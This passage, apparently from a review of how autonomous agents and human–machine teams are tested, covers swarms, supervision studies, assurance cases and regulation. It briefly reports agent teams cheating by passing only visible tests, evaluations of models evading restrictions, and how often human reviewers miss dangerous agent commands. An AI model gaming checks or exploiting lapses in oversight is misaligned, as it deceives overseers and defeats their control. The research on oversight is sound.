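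Both arguments assume that every agent follows the rule. A language model may not, although software that controls access to the forks could enforce it. Results from small groups of language models don't reliably predict results from larger ones. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari increased the number of Gemini agents from five to ten, the share of runs that deadlocked fell from 90% to 10%. They count a run as deadlocked if every fork is taken and no agent holds two, or if time runs out before every agent has eaten enough. Part of the fall may be because the first condition is harder to meet in a larger group, where it is more likely that at least one agent acts differently from the rest.

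### Groups whose members change

Sifakis and colleagues name validating systems with a changing number of agents as one of the two main problems in the field. A proof that holds for any fixed number of agents doesn't cover agents that arrive or leave while the system is running. For example, suppose a group of robots shares a single electronic permit, and only its holder may enter a doorway. If the holder leaves with the permit, no other robot can enter.

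Designers can prevent this by making the permit expire, but the time limit has to exceed the slowest crossing, including crossings by robot models that join the group later. If permits expire after 60 seconds, a robot that takes 70 seconds to cross will still be inside when another gets a new permit. Testers can add and remove robots at the worst moments, such as during a crossing or just after a permit expires.

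A useful approach is to write down what the safety argument requires of every agent in the group and admit only agents that meet those conditions. For the doorway, these conditions might be "crosses within 40 seconds" and "never enters without a permit". A new agent that meets them doesn't invalidate the argument, even if another company built it, and a runtime monitor can exclude any agent that stops meeting them. This approach covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. Testers should also pair an agent with partners its developers never used, since agents developed together may rely on shared habits.

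Richard and colleagues favour reassessing the whole system whenever its members or structure change. They quote Reid and colleagues' warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Removing an agent may not remove its influence. In Vaid's teams, an agent's cheat could remain available to others in later rounds through the shared record, so testers should check what newcomers inherit as well as how they behave on arrival.

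### Robot swarms

A robot swarm consists of many fairly simple robots that respond to their immediate surroundings, with none in charge. Its users seldom care about a particular robot, so the requirement can be that enough of them succeed. Suppose 100 robots search a field, at least 90 must still be working at the end, and each has a 5% chance of breaking down. If breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing more than ten is

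P(more than 10 of 100 fail) ≈ 1.1%.

The assumption that robots fail independently also needs testing. If all the robots run the same software, a single fault could stop every one of them. A partial breakdown can also do more harm than a complete one. Suppose each robot stays close to any neighbour whose radio it can hear. If a robot's wheels jam but its radio keeps working, its neighbours will stay beside it, and their own neighbours may stay too. This counts as one failure in the calculation, but much of the field goes unsearched. Testers should therefore disable the wheels, radio and sensors separately, in different numbers of robots.

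Engineers can gather evidence about a swarm at several levels. They can run a model checker on the rule each robot follows. They can then model how many robots are in each state, without tracking which ones, as in the calculation of waiting cars. Such a model is quick to run for a thousand robots, but it leaves out their positions. Simulations of individual robots can show whether positions matter, and trials with perhaps ten real robots can measure quantities that both the model and the simulations need, such as how often a message gets lost. Ten robots in a large field won't reveal the collisions and radio interference that a hundred might cause, so some trials should crowd them into a smaller space.

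### Is emergence untestable in principle?

Winikoff quotes a remark that building a system with emergent behaviour is like writing a specification that reads "surprise me". Moylan states that nobody can predict emergent behaviour by examining a system's parts in the traditional way.

Moylan's own account suggests otherwise. He adopts a classification with three kinds of emergence. Simple emergence is predictable, as when wings, an engine and controls together produce flight. Weak emergence is expected but can't be predicted from the parts alone, such as a traffic jam in which no car has broken down. Strong emergence is unexpected, and people discover it only when they simulate, test or use the system. A test of the whole system can therefore reveal even strong emergence. The argument is a reason not to rely on tests of separate parts, but even that case is slightly overstated, because anyone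 who knows the robots' rule can predict the standoff by imagining two of them at a doorway.

A narrower limit does hold in principle. No program can take an arbitrary rule for agents and always determine whether groups of every size will meet a given requirement. Engineers can still prove that a particular rule meets its requirement at every group size, as with the numbered forks, and can test particular groups without a proof.

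Testers can also miss emergent behaviour by measuring the wrong thing. In Vaid's teams, the automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests. A tester who tracked only the share of accepted submissions would have thought the teams were improving as the cheating spread.

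## How is a team of people and machines tested?

Suppose a person in a control room supervises the delivery robot and can take over its steering. A fallen branch blocks the middle of the pavement, with room to pass on either side. The robot starts to go left, the supervisor steers right, and the robot hits the branch. Sparrow and colleagues point out that when a person and a machine work as teammates, the team can fail even though each follows a plan that would have succeeded alone. Testers then can't attribute the failure to either one, so they have to test the two together.

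Armed forces traditionally built a machine first and then trained people to operate it. When the machine is autonomous, its designers decide part of the division of work in advance, such as which decisions it hands over to a person and how much warning it gives. Designers may expect too much of people, who are bad at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do. For example, Tesla's designers left stationary obstacles to the driver, and Uber relied on a safety driver. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that giving the person the smallest possible role is generally not the best design until machines make few enough errors to work alone. In 2018 they knew of no theory that could guide such designs, so they wanted developers to experiment early with real operators.

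### When a supervisor lowers the score

Let m be the share of choices that the machine gets right. Let r be the share of its errors that the supervisor repairs, and w the share of its correct choices that the supervisor wrongly overturns. The team's score is

T = m(1 − w) + (1 − m)r.

Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and the supervisor overturns 5% of its correct choices, which lowers the team's score by 4.5 percentage points. If the supervisor fixes half of the machine's errors, the team gains 5 points and scores 90.5%. If the supervisor fixes only 30% of them, the team gains 3 points and scores 88.5%, which is worse than the machine alone.

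A supervisor raises the team's score only if r/w is greater than m/(1 − m), where m is the share of choices the machine gets right, r is the share of its errors the supervisor corrects, and w is the share of its correct choices the supervisor wrongly overturns. This means r must be more than nine times w if the machine is right 90% of the time, and more than 99 times w if it is right 99% of the time. With the 99% machine, a supervisor who wrongly overturned 5% of correct choices would lower the team's score to about 95%, even if they corrected every error.

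This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a needless correction may delay the robot by a minute, while one of the robot's own errors may injure someone. If the machine is right 99% of the time, and the supervisor repairs 30% of its errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct choices, the supervisor prevents 30 errors and introduces 495 in 10,000 choices. Supervision is still worthwhile if the average error it prevents does more than 16.5 times as much harm as the average error it introduces.

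### 106 experiments with people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

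The result depended on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people scored 55% at recognising fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This may be because people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

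In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which resembles supervising an agent. If the pattern also holds for agents, supervision will reduce accuracy in more tasks as machines overtake people. But the results varied greatly between experiments. The experiments were also all published before July 2023, so they concern older AI. The analysis leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone.

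*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* objects that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Its reanalysis of the same papers found that human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. Because these comparisons are between different studies, other differences among the studies may explain the results.

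*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies and reports more favorable results for teams of people and AI. Most of the studies reported benefits, but they defined effectiveness in different ways and usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of patients' health. A benefit over a doctor working alone is also consistent with the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues.

### Trust that matches reliability

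A tester can't tell from a team's score what to fix. The 69% for hotel reviews could come from people who corrected none of the AI's errors and wrongly overturned about 5% of its correct answers, or from people who corrected half of its errors and wrongly overturned 24% of its correct answers. The first group needs to check the AI more, and the second needs to override it less often.

Trust is what a person expects of the machine, while reliance is what the person does with its output. Trust is *calibrated* if the person expects the machine to be as reliable as it actually is. People who expect too much tend to *over-rely* on the machine and accept its choices without checking them. Those who expect too little tend to *under-rely* on it and overrule good choices.

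A supervisor's trust in a machine can match its average reliability and still be wrong in every situation. Suppose the delivery robot makes the right choice 99% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog, and 18% of its trips are foggy. Overall, it is right about 90% of the time. A supervisor who always expects 90% will intervene too often in clear weather and too rarely in fog. Testers therefore need to compare trust with reliability separately for each kind of situation.

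A person who no longer takes part in the routine work can develop *out-of-the-loop* problems. Sparrow and colleagues describe three: the person may not know what the machine is doing or why, may notice too late that something has gone wrong, or may be too slow or out of practice to intervene. Suppose an error becomes visible three seconds before the robot rolls into the road. If the supervisor needs one second to notice, two to understand the situation and half a second to press the stop button, they will always be too late to stop it, however good their judgement.

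According to research that Richard and colleagues review, more automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces people's workload, but makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. As a system becomes more reliable, people pay less attention to it. The time they have to intervene is one of the best predictors of whether they take over successfully, and often matters more than their experience. A short test with frequent faults would hide these effects, so testers also need sessions in which nothing goes wrong for a long time.

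### Planting errors for the supervisor to find

In a typical experiment on supervision, researchers vary one feature of the team, such as how much the machine explains, and randomly assign people to the versions. They measure people's trust, reliance, workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. They also measure complacency, the tendency to depend on the machine too much and leave its errors uncorrected. Sparrow and colleagues also want testers to measure how accurately the machine interprets what the person is doing, and whether it communicates clearly and at the right moment.

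The most direct test is to plant errors among the machine's suggestions. Because the researchers know which suggestions are wrong, they can calculate both r and w. The test is fair only if the supervisor has enough information to recognise the errors.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a US Army Research Laboratory experiment with RoboLeader, a program that suggests routes for a convoy of one crewed and two robotic vehicles. Sixty people each supervised three simulated missions of about half an hour while also watching camera feeds for threats. RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from a commander's messages, which indicated whether a hazard was real or had cleared.

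One group saw only the suggestions. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the information behind it. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
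| Share of errors repaired (r) | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| Share of correct suggestions overturned (w) | 5% | 10% | 5% |

All three groups did better than RoboLeader alone, which would have made 12 correct decisions. Giving a reason greatly increased the share of errors that people fixed. It may also have made them overturn more correct suggestions, but that difference is only about half a decision per person and could be due to chance. When an agent is wrong a third of the time, the extra fixes matter more than the extra overturned suggestions. If people behaved the same way with an agent that was right 99% of the time, giving a reason would lower the team's score from 94% to 90%.

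Sparrow and colleagues cite a RoboLeader experiment of this design as evidence that a medium amount of explanation works best, because more causes overload and over-trust. Wright and colleagues give a narrower reason, which is that participants might not have known how much weight to give a four-hour-old report. In their second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and explanations made little difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions. The best amount of explanation therefore depends on what else the supervisor can see. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a later study in which greater transparency increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

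Wright and colleagues recruited 76 people for the first experiment but excluded the results of the three who fell asleep during their sessions. That is reasonable in a study of explanations, but a test of how well supervision works should include such people.

### Approving by habit

A third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, so its supervisors had good reason to stay alert. Coding agents may ask for permission dozens of times a day, and most of the requests are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

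A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, but so would someone who rejected 3% at random. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approval becomes routine. They suggest recording which recommendations people reject and why. Planted errors also help distinguish careful review from routine approval.

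Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

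The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. If a person who behaved like these testers had reviewed everything the check let through, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an expected 16 or so extra catches. The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, so together they provided less protection than two independent checks would have.

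Anthropic was comparing its own product with manual review. The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than at work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the automatic check wrongly blocks safe ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for important changes to live systems.

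People did much better in an experiment on everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of the seven. The short session and the large share of bad actions may partly explain the higher rate, although the tasks and people also differed. To learn how well supervisors will do in real use, testers should plant errors about as rarely as real ones occur, which requires many more sessions.

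Another group in the same experiment wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

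Professional developers also approve many actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer who reads all the code can still miss a command that deletes data or reads a password, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

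Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve requests with less scrutiny. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review. These findings come from volunteers describing their own habits, so they don't establish why developers approve actions without close review or how common this is among developers generally.

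Supervision is also tiring. In the same survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn tool designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A program that learned from such approvals would keep allowing actions that a person had approved out of habit when tired.

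Military staff could face the same problem under greater time pressure. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that reassigns tasks whenever the status of a unit changes. The system would determine how many recommendations each officer must review, and officers would have the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense. If they approve almost everything, the system is effectively making those decisions. Richard and colleagues left supervision out of their assessment of test methods, partly because testing it requires studies with people.

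### A clearer view of the agent's work

One explanation for poor supervision is that agents show people the wrong things. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using an agent that operates websites. In their first study, 12 people used an existing interface that lists the agent's steps with screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and the person and agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.

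The researchers then built an interface that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed errors with the old interface. Participants across the studies often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. The samples are too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Testers who measured only speed and confidence would have rated the new interface a clear success, so testers also need to count the errors people miss.

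### Reviewing fewer decisions

People may supervise better if they review fewer but more important decisions. Anthropic's users reject 3% of the agent's requests to carry out single actions but 39% of the plans it proposes before it starts, so they evidently read many of the plans. But some of these rejections may be matters of taste, and nobody planted dangerous plans to test how often users would catch them.

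Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they do more to supervise agents than respond to permission requests. They set limits before the work starts, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. An experiment that measures only those responses will therefore miss much of what supervisors do. Early limits can prevent errors that would be hard to notice later.

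While an agent works, a program can select which of its decisions a person should see. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A supervisor who looks at all 1,000 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones, the rate for Anthropic's testers late in their sessions, stops one every two days. If a program selects 50 actions that include eight of the dangerous ones, and the supervisor, with more time for each, catches 60% of those eight, the supervisor stops about five a day.

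The other two dangerous actions never reach a person. To find out how many the program misses, testers can plant errors for it to find and have people check a random sample of the actions it didn't select. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether such programs can identify important choices the agent didn't tell the user about, such as an assumption about an incomplete instruction. It also tests whether they can find the evidence a person needs to check those choices.

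### How many agents can one person supervise?

Richard and colleagues cite studies in which supervision got worse when one person had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. They don't propose a maximum number of machines per person, which would depend on how often the machines need help and how quickly they need it.

Suppose each delivery robot asks for help twice an hour, and the supervisor takes a minute on average to deal with a request. Thirty robots would fill the whole hour, but the limit is much lower because requests sometimes arrive together. If they arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives an average wait of about

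b / (1 − b) minutes,

where b is the share of the supervisor's time that requests take up. With 10 robots, b is one third and the average wait is half a minute. With 15 it is one minute, with 20 it is two, and with 27 it is nine. If a robot stuck in the road should wait no more than a minute on average, one person can supervise about 15 robots.

Even 15 may be too many, because the calculation covers only robots that request help. A robot that has misread a sign won't request it, and a supervisor who spends half of every hour answering requests has less time to notice the mistake. Testers can measure this effect by planting such errors while gradually adding robots, and recording the share the supervisor corrects at each fleet size. They should run the test at the busiest time the team is likely to face and near the end of a shift.

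## How does incomplete evidence support a decision to deploy?

Suppose the delivery robot's maker has recorded thousands of clean test trips, repaired the failures it found in simulation and measured how many errors a supervisor catches. None of these results is enough on its own for the town council to decide whether to allow the robot onto its pavements. Researchers at IDA similarly concluded that military commanders need some basis besides the usual diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests for relying on an autonomous system in situations unlike the tested ones.

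Engineers often use an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, they usually call the case a safety case. Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into three parts. The claim states what must hold, the evidence is what testers observed, and the argument explains why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in use. They think autonomy mainly weakens the argument. A council can have a precise claim and accurate data but still lack a good reason to think the data support the claim.

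### A small case for a delivery robot

Suppose the maker claims that the robot will make a dangerous decision on fewer than one in 1,000 trips on this town's pavements, in daylight and without snow, until 30 June. The claim follows from four premises, and an assessor has written down how much they doubt each one.

| Premise | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Under test conditions, the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 3,270 trips with no dangerous decision recorded | 5% |
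| Testers would have recognised a dangerous decision | They caught nearly all the errors planted in recordings | 3% |
| Test trips resemble real ones | Weather and traffic logs from both | 10% |
| Neither the robot nor the town will change in a way that matters | Frozen software and a promise of notice from the council | 7% |

Other results affect the calculation less directly, through the assessor's confidence before the first trip. Component tests, proofs about the decision rules and a search that found few remaining faults might make the assessor 50% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives the 5% in the first row. A claim about injuries instead of decisions would need further premises about the runtime monitor and the human supervisor.

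The chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts, even if the doubts are related. The assessor's confidence in the claim should therefore be at least

1 − (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.07) = 0.75.

Tripling the number of clean trips would almost remove the first doubt but raise the total only to about 80%. The case is weakest at the third and fourth premises, and more trips of the same kind would not strengthen either. The maker would do better to find out how test trips differ from real ones.

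### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent plans military operations well". They propose ten narrower claims instead. The first three are about specification, the next three are about stability over time, and the last four are about the composition of several agents.

| Claim | Main weakness of current methods |
|---|---|
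| 1. The agent is trustworthy in a delimited role and context | Contested operations are harder to describe in advance than roads |
| 2. Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Labelling every step is expensive, and model judges change their verdicts when testers reword the instructions |
| 3. Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect | A goal in ordinary language is too vague to prove |
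| 4. Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Nobody has a standard criterion for when an agent's goals have drifted |
| 5. Testers can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was warranted | Developers rarely record where each memory came from |
| 6. Corrections reach everything that depends on a faulty memory in time | Copies spread between sessions and agents |
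| 7. Testers re-establish for the group the confidence they had in its members, and can explain any difference | Nobody has shown that a few interacting factors cause most group failures |
| 8. Testers can observe and characterise the messages between agents | Agents write the messages during the run, and protocols for recording who delegated what are new |
| 9. Testers can trace a group's failure to its origin and measure how errors spread | Checks between agents catch malformed messages but miss plausible false ones |
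| 10. Testers can detect and characterise emergent capabilities or goals | Nobody has validated the thresholds for raising an alarm |

The claims about a delimited role, correct steps and enforced rules are closest to usable, along with the part of claim 4 about variation between runs. These depend on mature methods. Claims 5 to 10 rest largely on early proposals, many of which exist only as preprints and which nobody has validated in military command.

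One proposal for claim 3 is a contract that an agent must satisfy with at least a stated probability, because nobody can guarantee how a random process will behave on every run. If an agent satisfies its contract in 99% of runs, independently each time, it still has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 runs. Such a contract may be enough for choosing a supply route, but it is not enough for preventing an action that must never happen.

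Claim 6 is harder to establish than it sounds. By the time an engineer deletes the delivery robot's note that nobody is ever at home in Mill Lane, the robot may have used it to plan next week's rounds and passed it to two other robots. Deleting the original note doesn't correct the plan or the other robots' copies. Researchers have proposed recording which plans and summaries derive from which memories, so that software can repair them all, but harm can continue until every copy is corrected.

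None of the ten claims covers supervision, so a case built from them couldn't support a promise that a human will catch the agent's mistakes.

### Evidence that comes only from use

Some doubts can't shrink before release. The council can limit the damage while it learns by admitting the robots in stages.

After 3,000 clean trips, the dangerous-decision rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the council admitted 200 robots making 20 trips a day each, that rate would mean four dangerous decisions a day. Five robots would make one every ten days. After 30 days they would have added another 3,000 trips, and if those were also clean, the upper limit would halve. The council could then allow 6,000 trips in the next stage with the same worst case as before. In general, after n clean trips the 95% limit is about 3/n, so a stage of n more trips should produce no more than

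n × 3/n = 3 dangerous decisions on average.

The record can therefore double at every stage without raising this worst case. The calculation assumes that the next stage resembles the last, but this may not hold as a fleet grows. For example, 200 robots might meet in doorways and swamp their supervisor with requests, problems that will be rare with five.

A stage also needs indicators that can show trouble before anyone gets hurt. The most useful ones test a premise of the case. Suppose the assessor accepted that test trips resemble real ones partly because both logs showed fog on 2% of trips. If 8% of the first 1,000 real trips are foggy, that premise is false, even if every parcel has arrived safely. A maker who counted only injuries would take much longer to notice the problem.

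Testers need a new baseline when behaviour changes, but careless updates can hide a slow decline. Suppose a monitor compares each week with the previous one and raises an alarm if the share of poor choices rises by two percentage points. A steady rise of one point a week would add 20 points in 20 weeks without an alarm. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to pair adaptive baselines with a fixed reference, such as a frozen copy of the approved agent.

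Running a full set of new tests after every small update would be impractical. The US medical regulator lets makers of medical devices agree on certain modifications with it in advance. Richard and colleagues suggest something similar for agents, along with rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after a declared change. For the robot, the evidence about route choice might still be valid after a battery change, but a new route planner would invalidate most of it.

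Finally, an approval can expire. The council's approval might lapse on 30 June, or earlier if more than 4% of trips take place in fog, the council permits scooters or the maker replaces the planner. These terms require the maker to show that the case still holds. Otherwise, the approval continues by default and somebody else has to prove that the robot has become unsafe. Richard and colleagues also want a named owner for each remaining uncertainty. They do not specify how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal.

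### What institutions demand, and who judges

Bengio and colleagues include "validated deployment" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but say governance for them is only beginning to emerge. Rules for weapons and vehicles are more developed.

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems offers test teams advice, while Directive 3000.09 sets binding rules for autonomous weapons. The directive's January 2023 version requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests, including against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must go through testing again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. US law separately requires the Pentagon's director of operational testing to report on whether a major weapon programme's tests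 were adequate before it enters full production. These reviewers are outside the programme but mostly inside the department. Because the directive covers weapons, software that only presents a commander with options may not need the senior review.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires the maker of a driverless vehicle to produce a safety case. Its lead author was Koopman, who later reconstructed the Cruise crash. The standard has long lists of topics and hazards that the case must address, which makes it harder to leave one out unnoticed. The case must also include indicators measured in the field, each with a threshold tied to one of its claims. The standard sets no pass mark or number of test miles. An independent assessor checks the case. The assessor may work for the same company if sufficiently separate from the project, and has no legal power to keep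 the vehicle off the road.

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, record safety-relevant data and keep monitoring the vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the two proposed instruments, lists virtual, track and real-world testing as required parts of validation. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

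Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a government approval authority reviews the safety case in countries that apply the UN Regulation, while a designated assessor may review it in countries that apply the Global Technical Regulation. The reviewer must decide whether the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This standard is hard to measure because the crash rates available for comparison with Waymo's fleet include drunk and drowsy drivers.

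These rules are also unfinished. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls them a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and in-service monitoring on the agenda of a working group due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

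AI companies mostly judge their own safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) on their most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that, under the guidelines, several senior managers review the document and each can veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

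OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extended the approach from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. The evidence includes tests of whether the model evades restrictions, tests of how easily people can monitor it, and replays of recorded coding work. Before public release, OpenAI also examines the alerts the model triggered during staff use, and outside organisations test the most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

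Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The pilot gives outsiders a closer view of the evidence but is a much weaker check than a government's power to refuse approval.

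### Arguing for what one already believes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People told to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away whatever doesn't fit. She would rather engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe.

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In 2009 an official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

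Bias can do harm even when every reported number is true. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous decision once in 333 trips. It has only a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trips without one, so a clean record looks like good evidence of a lower rate. Now suppose that after each failure the maker decides the trip was unrepresentative, perhaps because a child ran at the robot, and begins a new series of 1,000. With up to five attempts, the chance of obtaining a clean series is

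1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

An assessor who saw only the last series would badly overrate it. The maker can prevent this by setting the rules for excluding trips before testing starts and by reporting every attempt.

Defenders of assurance cases usually recommend independent review. Reviewers with no stake in the launch are more likely to ask about the discarded trips, if they can see the raw records. But independence is not enough by itself. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, whose work the Haddon-Cave review also criticised severely. One could test reviewers in the same way as supervisors, by planting a few known flaws in a case and counting how many they find.

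A second reply is to search deliberately for *defeaters*, facts that would break the argument. For the premise that test trips resemble real ones, a defeater might be a school whose pupils fill the pavement at four o'clock, when no test took place. The people making the argument should write these down and say what they did to check them. When Anthropic investigated its models' attacks on real systems, further experiments led the company to change its first explanation, which shows the value of such checks.

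Authors can also state their confidence as a number, as the robot's assessor did. Readers can then argue about the 10% for unrepresentative trips instead of about whether the robot is "safe". But the numbers can seem more precise than they are. In 2017 two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, reviewed proposed ways of calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that these methods could produce implausible results. The simple sum for the robot also includes only the doubts that somebody thought to list. If nobody had considered changes in the town, the assessor would have reported 82% confidence instead of 75% on the same evidence.

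### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

There is much less evidence that assurance cases work than the rules that depend on it would suggest. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases and set out the evidence for and against each. Their survey can show what experienced people believe and why, but it did not compare accident rates with and without assurance cases.

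Past use of safety cases doesn't isolate their effect either. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. It also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so we couldn't credit any later improvement to safety cases alone.

A controlled trial would have to be large. Suppose 10% of comparable projects normally suffer a serious accident and assurance cases halve that share. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

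(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² ≈ 430

projects in each group. Smaller experiments could still measure something useful, such as whether teams that write a case find more planted faults before release than teams given the same time for further testing.

Bengio and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use them. An assurance case might help by requiring developers to write down their assumptions and support them with evidence. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, one assumption would have been that the models couldn't reach the internet. A fresh check of the network would probably have shown that this was false, but copying a sentence from the previous exercise would not have.
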